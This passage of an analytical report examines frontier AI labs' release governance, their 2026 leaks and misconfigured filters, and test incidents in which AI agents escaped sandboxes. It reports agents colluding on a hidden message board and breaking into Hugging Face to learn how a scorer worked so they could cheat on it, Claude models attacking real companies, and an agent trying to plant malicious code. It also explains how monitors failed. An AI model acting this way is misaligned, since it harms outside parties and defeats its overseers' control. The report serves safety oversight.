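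OpenAI was slower to tell the public. It disclosed the withdrawal in July 2026, at least ten weeks after the model posted its results. In the meantime, it celebrated the model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning the problem, and nobody outside the company could ask whether the original approval had been sound.

A company can make its approvals easier to reverse by limiting each one to certain people and systems and to a fixed period, after which it lapses unless renewed. Fifty researchers using a model for two weeks, without access to the training code, would probably run into many of the problems that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed. The company also needs someone on duty who can withdraw the model without calling a meeting, because agents can do a lot of damage overnight.

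### Releasing the model

Before approving a release, decision-makers need to know what the model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. At OpenAI, staff write a report on each. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from several departments, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group can ask for stronger protections or a delay, but the leadership has the final say, as AiNews points out.

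Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case before general release, a rule it announced with an earlier version of its policy (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds a section on governance. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

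| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025, with a replacement in preparation in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who prepares the evidence | Internal specialists, with comments from colleagues and usually outside experts | Staff who report separately on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who write a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
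| If safeguards are not ready | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | No deployment at High; safeguards needed during development at Critical | No general release without an approved safety case |

At all three companies, the people who decide are employees, and most of them have reasons to want the launch. Anthropic's trust comes closest to an outside veto, but the trust and the board must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals' models. Otherwise they receive the report, along with the internal criticism of it, after the chief executive and the officer have signed it. Anthropic gives no rule for what happens if the two signers disagree.

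In April 2026 the trust gained the power to demand an outside review of any risk report, though the review may finish after the decision. Anthropic's staff can also object. At least 200 employees see each report without redactions, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. Until July the company promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some material had become too sensitive to share so widely. This tighter compartmentalisation left fewer people able to challenge a release.

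### When the safeguards are not ready

The hardest case for these procedures is a finished model whose safeguards aren't ready. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve companies with published safety policies had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, had committed to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

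Anthropic had the best-known commitment of this kind until February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Even the old promise allowed some flexibility. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company needed stronger protections and could not put them in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had also turned towards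 competitiveness, and the strongest protections looked impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

The ambiguity Anthropic cites is real, and OpenAI ran into it with Astra. But the difficulty of building the protections doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because a company that can't build them can still pause. Anthropic's more important argument is that careless competitors would set the pace. If that is right, the promise was a mistake from the start; otherwise, Anthropic gave up a good promise shortly before it would have become difficult to keep.

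Critics mostly object that people relied on the promise. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had, in almost every conversation, described the policy as an explicit commitment and urged the commenter to hold the company to it. But the commenter said that the comments of Holden Karnofsky, who defended the rewrite, had seemed consistent over time. Another participant disagreed, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

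In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without defining the fourth level in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that the current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website but had not mentioned it in the main list of changes.

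Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead with a model past the AI research threshold. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it also promises to wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Both promises depend on knowing a lot about competitors. Anthropic concedes it often won't have that knowledge, and it has no duty to wait when it is unsure.

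Since the rewrite, though, Anthropic has paused several times when its policy did not require it to, and in April it amended the policy to make clear that it can still do so. This is decent evidence that the company will accept some delay without a rule, but no pause so far has threatened its competitive position. In June it published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown but did not pause alone, and four days later it released a model that topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web.

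Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. A list of findings that would convince him would help, particularly if the company could not quietly shorten it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports and also propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, and they can take effect on the day they are published. Anthropic could instead apply any loosening of the policy only to models it has not yet begun to train.

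### Less time for testing

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Larger tests also need more computing power and sometimes expensive inputs. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that for a harder hacking test he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

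Short testing periods are most likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of every 1,000 long test runs, and testers can manage 200 runs a day. They would have a 45% chance of seeing it at least once in three days, and a 95% chance in 15 days.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that outside testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before launch. Starting earlier would also give testers more time without delaying the release, although they would have to repeat some tests on the finished model.

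A rushed approval usually leaves evidence in a company's documents. An auditor could compare when the company saved the final copy of the model, when the last test finished, when someone signed the approval, and when the model launched. If the signature came within hours of the last result, the signer had little time to consider it. If the tests ended before the final copy existed, the company approved a model that it hadn't fully tested. Other signs are safeguards scheduled for after launch, internal objections with no written reply, and a policy that changed just before it was applied to the model.

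Anthropic published some traces of this kind in 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which was trivial. But some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, and this could have made the model look weaker than it was. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter one had forced teams to rush. That was reasonable in 2024, but stronger models now come out every few months, so a six-month interval could skip one entirely.

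### Releasing to a few people first

A company that doubts its safeguards can first release a model to a small group of users. OpenAI did something similar with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It withheld the full model at first and released it in stages over the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the strategy came from a policy team run by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

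In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to around 40 companies. It believed the model could find thousands of unpatched flaws across every major operating system and browser, so the restriction gave defenders a chance to fix them before attackers had the same ability. But a restricted release still creates new accounts to protect, and an unauthorised group used a contractor's credentials to gain access on the day of the announcement.

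The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in ability to Mythos Preview, with safeguards that block high-risk requests. It also made Mythos 5, a version without the strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* reports that the US government ordered restrictions on Fable within days. Anthropic had therefore approved, under its own procedures, a release that the government was not willing to accept.

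Two months may have been long enough for Anthropic to build the filters but not for defenders to fix the flaws. A model can find a flaw in minutes, but a software maintainer has to write a repair, test it and persuade users to install it. A company that releases in stages should therefore decide in advance what result will allow the next stage to begin, such as partners having fixed most of the serious flaws they found. If the next stage starts on a set date instead, the restricted release only delays the launch and doesn't ensure that the flaws are fixed first.

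### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced measures to slow the training, release and internal use of Anthropic's new models. The company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei described this wait as an experiment.

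Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the training delay. Its main purpose was to allow time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. In September, after the summer's pauses, Roon had hoped that companies would act "proactively" next time, and this delay fits that description.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. Most of the progress continues because Anthropic's other research goes on while pretraining waits.

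Both numbers can be right, because Amodei was describing how much time Anthropic loses and Lifland was estimating how much later the danger arrives. The delay gives the security team about six more weeks to prepare to protect the next model's weights from theft. But by Lifland's estimate, it postpones AI that can do AI research by itself by only a couple of days. That estimate covers only the pretraining delay, but moving staff to safety work probably slows Anthropic's research as well.

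The same group estimates that the 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the time when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, and would prefer an even longer wait.

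These estimates assume that the company applies the rule strictly, but its staff will have to decide which models advance the frontier and which uses count as capabilities research. For example, an engineer who asks the new model to fix the software that runs training jobs slightly improves the next model, whatever the engineer intends. The wait is easiest to enforce if the model has no access to training code for two weeks, while safety researchers study it.

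Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time is necessary. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research now to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and would resume, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Delays of weeks or months are useful if the alignment problem needs only another year or two of careful work, but they are mostly practice if it is as hard as Lifland thinks.

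Amodei has said Anthropic will postpone the training run again if necessary. In January, the people deciding will have an idle cluster and competitors at most a few months behind, so they should write down the standard for starting the run before then.

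## Preventing release and configuration mistakes

A company can decide carefully what to release and then publish something else by accident, or switch off a safeguard without realising it. Three such mistakes at Anthropic came to light in 2026, and checks that take relatively little effort would probably have caught each of them.

### Files that were public by default

Anthropic publishes its website with an outside supplier's content management system. In March 2026, every image, PDF and draft page that staff uploaded went into a central store and became public unless someone changed a setting. The website didn't link to the drafts, but the store required no login and returned files to anyone who knew how to request them.

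Close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible in this way (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). Most were leftover logos and banners, but one was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, and others described a private retreat for European chief executives. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Fortune told Anthropic on 26 March, and the company closed the store the same day. It is unclear how long the files had been exposed, but with that default setting each one could have been public since its upload.

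Anthropic blamed the leak on "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools were not involved. It also said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, customer data or security architecture. That is a fair description of the files, but the leak still undercut Anthropic's plan to introduce the model slowly and give defenders a head start on hackers. The public, including people who might want to steal the model, learned that it existed before the company was ready to announce it.

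### A debugging file in a software update

Five days later, Anthropic published a routine update of Claude Code on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. Programmers usually compress this kind of code before release, which makes it smaller and harder to read. To trace bugs, they keep a source map, a file that matches the compressed code to the original. According to Ng (2026), in *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets*, the update accidentally included a source map. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that this file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage with nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code.

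Chaofan Shou quickly found the file, and within hours other people had copied the code across GitHub, a code-sharing site, so withdrawing the update could not get it back. The archive held Claude Code's "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using tools and restricts what it does. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered the product, so the bigger loss was probably the exposure of dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released.

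Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it was introducing measures to prevent another. It had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

The second leak needed two failures. A person or a script put the wrong file in the package, and the archive was open to anyone who had its address. If the archive had required a login, the file would have revealed little more than a link that didn't work.

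### Eleven months without biology filters

The third mistake lasted much longer. Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, and it uses this data in training. In May 2025 it first deployed models with filters that block help with biological weapons, but the filters blocked nothing on the contractors' platforms until April 2026, because traffic from those platforms carried a flag, a software switch meant only for internal use. The Next Web reports that the flag turned off logging as well as blocking, so no reviewer saw the conversations the filters should have caught.

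About 50,000 people exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models during those months. Most could hold open-ended conversations, not just score fixed answers. Anthropic acknowledged that screening at many of its vendors could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker, and that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired. The contractors who got an unauthorised key to Mythos Preview in April 2026 also used that model without the biology filters.

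According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), Anthropic itself found the gap some time after publishing its first risk report in February. That report did not cover the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the biological and chemical risk as of February from "very low" to "low". It disclosed the gap publicly in August, four months after closing it.

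Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent to the models for signs of misuse. It flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks real harm is very unlikely, partly because most of the conversations were short.

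The review is more reassuring about ordinary contractors than about red-teamers. Anthropic said that an attacker would have used a red-teaming job to get access, because alarming questions are part of that work. If five of the 378 red-teaming conversations had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a one in three chance of including any of them.

Outsiders discovered both March leaks, because a leak is visible from outside the company. They can't see that a filter is missing, and a contractor who came across the problem would have had little reason to mention it. Companies therefore need their own alarms most for safeguards whose failures people are unlikely to notice or report.

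### Checks that would have helped

The simplest control for software packages is a list of the files that may be released. Many release tools can instead use a list of files to leave out, but this lets through any new kind of file that nobody thought to exclude. If someone forgets an entry on a list of permitted files, the product breaks, and the engineers find out when they test it.

A company should also inspect the finished package. Engineers normally review source code, but a source map appears only when a program builds the release, so even a careful reviewer could miss it. An automatic check can unpack the release on a clean machine, look for unexpected file types or a sudden change in size, and test whether each link inside opens without a login. The link test would have caught the open archive as well. The check takes minutes and needs human attention only if something looks wrong.

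Second approvers are more useful if they see how a release differs from the last one. Most people will glance at a package of several hundred files and approve it, but they are much less likely to miss a note that the release adds one debugging file that no earlier release contained. When a setting changes, the approver should likewise see which accounts or files are about to become public, not just a line of configuration.

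Making uploads private by default would have prevented most of the website leak. An employee who forgets to make a private file public leaves a picture missing from a web page, and someone fixes it that morning, whereas nobody inside the company would notice a file left public by mistake. Most staff had probably never thought about the setting, since they are unlikely to have made thousands of separate decisions to leave old banners public.

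A company can detect a missing safeguard by comparing the number of conversations its models held with the number its filters examined. On the contractor platforms, the models handled about 400,000 exchanges a day, and comparing that figure with the filters' logs would have shown a gap on the first day. Staff can also test every route to the model each morning with a harmless message that the filter should block, and raise an alarm if the model answers. Exemptions should expire unless someone renews them, and no single switch should be able to turn off both a safeguard and its logs.

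Keeping the logs on would have added very little work for reviewers. The later review flagged 1,197 conversations over eleven months, or between three and four a day. The live filters might have flagged more, but a small team could have handled several times that number.

### When two checks are worth only one

Suppose a company makes 20,000 releases a year, counting software updates, web pages and changes to settings, and one in 1,000 is faulty. A check that catches 90% of those 20 faults lets two through. If a second check also catches 90%, and its misses are independent of the first's, only one fault gets through every five years on average. If both checks miss faults for the same reason, two still get through each year.

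| Checks | Faults a year that get through, from 20,000 releases | From 160,000 releases |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 2 | 16 |
| Two checks that fail for unrelated reasons | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Two checks, the second blind to half of what the first misses | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Two checks that fail for the same reason | 2 | 16 |

If the second check can't detect half of the faults that the first one misses, more than five times as many get through as with unrelated checks. Two engineers who read the same source code probably have at least that much overlap in what they miss, since neither looks at the finished package. An engineer and a program that unpacks the release overlap much less. The contractor platforms resembled the table's last row, because blocking and logging looked like separate protections but a single flag disabled both.

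In the right-hand column, AI agents help the company release eight times as much. Unless its people and agents become more careful, faults rise eightfold too, even though every check works as well as before. A third check, unrelated to the first two, that catches 90% of the remaining faults would bring the 1.6 down to 0.16, slightly below the original figure.

Adding another human approver is a poor way to get that third check. Even at 20,000 releases a year, one person would have to approve about 77 every working day, which would take more than six hours at five minutes each. If software sends a person only the releases that add a new kind of file or make something public, say one in 40, the approver gets about two a day and has time to review them properly.

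### Whether human error is an explanation

Anthropic's explanation for the March leaks is probably true but incomplete. It gave a similar explanation in January 2024, after a contractor sent a file of customer names and credit balances to a third party, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic confirms it suffered a data leak* (2024).

In the company's defence, large organisations make mistakes like these, including ones with a long tradition of secrecy. In late 2025, as Nolan describes, Apple launched a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active, which let anyone with a browser read the site's code. Suppliers make such mistakes too. In 2025 Surge AI, a data-labelling firm, kept a list of websites for its workers on Claude to use or avoid in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider flagged it, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted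 and banned websites*. Anthropic said it had not known about the list.

But if such mistakes are normal, a company can predict them and should have safeguards to stop them from reaching the public. "Human error" explains how the wrong file got into the package but not why nothing caught it, particularly 13 months after a similar leak from the same product.

Paz told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, and that large companies usually require several checks, "like a vault requiring several keys to open". Anthropic, which knows its own process better than an outsider does, said that nobody had bypassed the safeguards. If Paz is right, the safeguards were too easy to avoid. If Anthropic is right, they were in use and still let half a million lines of code out, so a control was missing. That is arguably worse, because a company can fix a shortcut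 by enforcing its existing rules.

Anthropic's account of the filter gap is a better model. The company named the flag, corrected its earlier risk rating and concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Other known cases supported that conclusion. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that a filter meant to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. It also blamed a misconfigured test environment for the three break-ins by its models that it had disclosed in July. In his *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz was concerned by the mistakes and by how long they often last and how widely they apply.

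After several failures of this kind, the company would be sensible to look for others. It would list every safeguard and its exemptions, then test whether each safeguard works for every way of accessing its models. If it published the results, outsiders could judge whether the filter gap was a rare lapse.

### What the cases mean for model weights

None of the three mistakes exposed model weights. The website store held publicity material, the archive held a product's code, and the contractors could talk to models but not copy them. These systems are separate from the ones that hold weights, so the incidents are weak evidence either way about how well Anthropic protects its weights.

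Weights are also harder to publish by accident, because nobody would overlook two terabytes in a routine software update. A more realistic danger is that someone saves a copy of a model in an open storage location, where it could be as easy to download as the Claude Code archive. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic restricts where in the cloud staff may store weights, which should help if the restriction covers every copy. Limits on traffic leaving a secure cluster would not protect a copy that is already outside it.

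The leaks may have helped thieves indirectly. Paz said the source code could show sophisticated attackers how Anthropic's internal systems connect and help them get around safeguards.

The filter gap did not involve model weights, but it has the most worrying implication for their security. An engineer might lift the limit on outgoing data for one large, legitimate transfer and forget to restore it. Work would continue as usual, and the company might not find out unless it regularly tested the limit by trying to exceed it.

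## Supervising tests of dangerous capabilities

When a company tests how well a new model can hack, it switches off the filters that normally block hacking. It needs the unfiltered result to decide how strong the filters must be.

In these tests, testers run a model with the fewest restrictions and tell it to break into something. Many tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to hack a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic points out that these exercises reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times, so even a very rare accident will probably happen eventually. With the other safeguards off, the sandbox is often all that keeps the model away from real computers, so people need to monitor whether it holds. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that three organisations had not monitored this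 closely enough.

| Tests | Who was watching | What they assumed | When they noticed | What they paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face on 11–13 July | On-call security staff with general monitoring tools | Agents could not reach the internet or each other | 19 July | The test, then all work on the main model involved |
| Anthropic, three cases, the earliest from April | Mostly automated reviews of a sample of transcripts, afterwards | The test machines had no internet access | 24 July | All hacking tests |
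| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 25–28 July | Security staff with general monitoring tools | Agents would use the internet only to get tools for the task | 28 July | All related tests, and access to the most capable models |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared information on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attackers ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four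 private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the right flag, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know what this meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal server that supplied them with software. Investigators found that someone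 had taken administrator control of the server, so they rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early the next day.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert the day before about its internal systems, which the agents had also attacked. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out. Detection took eight days from the first breach of Hugging Face, and nearly eight weeks from the unauthorised internet access in May.

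IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the judgement that OpenAI's security team clearly knew its agents were exploiting the server and still did not add enough monitoring. OpenAI says those in charge of the response did not grasp the significance of agents communicating with each other. Both accounts are probably true. The responders treated the July outage as a security fault in one server and fixed it, but they did not ask why the agents kept attacking the server.

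OpenAI already had a suitable monitor, which used AI models to read the reasoning of other models. The company ran it in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitor it was running by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is somewhat flattering because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, but even an older version would have been much better than none.

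Shutting the model down also took longer than it should have. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another saved copy. An up-to-date inventory of model copies would have helped.

### The warnings from employees

According to the New York Times investigation in DT Next, the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring of tests sent their emails months before the break-in, and executives responded by pointing to the release date. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result. They also said workers had raised such concerns for months, including questions about flaws in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety, and that managers had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

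Drew Pusateri, the OpenAI spokesman, said that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees gave the warnings. The claim that nothing followed, however, comes from the employees. OpenAI has since acknowledged, without mentioning the emails, that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

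In their reply, the executives treated monitoring as something that would delay the release. Extending an existing monitor to more tests would have taken some work, but probably less than the two-week training pause and the investigation that followed the break-in. A company could avoid this mistake by sending warnings about a test to someone who isn't responsible for the release date and requiring that person to answer in writing.

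### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July. They stopped all hacking tests that day after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet, and by the next day they had identified three incidents. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

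All three incidents happened in tests by Irregular, an outside security company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about the connection until the search. In the most serious case, four runs with Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a third company, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents.

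Even this search missed a case. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found more runs with internet access. According to Anthropic's later alignment assessment, one group included an incident that had gone unnoticed since January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic usually reviews a sample of transcripts, which was a poor way to find events this rare. The three July cases came from only six runs, so a random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that logs of hacking tests are full of suspicious activity by design, and that existing monitors mostly flag the hacking that testers asked for. The incidents usually happened hundreds of steps into a run.

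Irregular also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, which involve thousands of simulations. The same flawed test affected several of its customers. If developers share a supplier, one mistake can affect all of them, and each may assume that another has checked the supplier's work.

### The British test with internet access

The third organisation was AISI, a government tester. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models were run a total of 122 times, with the developers' hacking filters off and internet access deliberately on. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious action was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project using fake accounts. A human maintainer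 refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

AISI staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of an alert about unusual outgoing data and ended every run within an hour. Out-Law News reports that AISI disabled all users' access to the tested models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. But the agents had begun misbehaving on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself as it ran.

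AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Its staff will now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

### What Anthropic now asks of testers

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by the end of August. By then, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally.

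Testers should use a sandbox without internet access unless the test needs it. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and testers must verify this before every evaluation because test environments change. Such a check would have caught the open connection at Irregular, where nobody had confirmed a claim in the prompt. Irregular now also plans to recheck the names of fictional companies, since someone can register a matching web address at any time.

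The model should then try to escape the sandbox before the real test begins. It first studies the sandbox's configuration, and it is instructed to stop and report if it gets out. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This step is a response to the OpenAI case, in which agents found unknown flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested.

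Anthropic recommends probing at length, because a short trial will probably miss a flaw that only one agent in 1,000 would find, but about five agents would escape through it in a test of 5,000 runs. Probing also relies on the model trying its best, so it would protect much less against a model that hid an escape route to use later.

Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and at least some of those were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In the AISI case, badly configured prompts led some agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, although others misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

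This is probably the hardest step to follow. METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether someone can exploit a software flaw, which is why ExploitGym included impossible tasks. If testers drop every unsolved task, they lose the ones that would best show whether a new model is more capable than the last. As a compromise, testers could keep those tasks but limit how long agents can work on them and watch the agents more closely, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to turn to forbidden methods the longer they worked. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task and stop.

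The prompt should state what the model may attack, what it may do and which networks are off limits. Anthropic wants testers to phrase the limits as instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than claims such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think the real internet is part of the simulation. Anthropic's earlier prompts told Claude it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. AISI had not told its agents what they must not do online.

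Instructions can lose their effect during a long run, however. In its later assessment, Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps after reading it. The incidents occurred in runs of 10 to 34 hours. Testers therefore shouldn't count on a clear prompt to stop an attack that is already under way, though it may keep a model from starting one.

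Finally, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the model goes beyond the permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. All three organisations lacked such a monitor. Telling the monitor what is in scope also helps with Irregular's problem, because the monitor can then treat only attacks on the assigned target as normal. Anthropic's version blocks an out-of-scope action before it takes effect.

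Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The new blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor therefore needs evidence from a source other than the model's own writing, such as a record of which outside addresses the model contacted.

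Outside testers on schedules like Irregular's don't have time to probe the sandbox at length as well, so developers that want them to follow these practices will have to give them access earlier.

### OpenAI's changes and a second escape

OpenAI removed the software server from its test environments and put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work. It is also expanding its automated attacks on its own sandboxes. It now requires a monitor to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing where the model uses tools.

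It also changed what responders must do. In June, on-call staff could leave a suspicious test running because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Now, after the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which should make it harder to restart tests as quickly as it did on 7 July.

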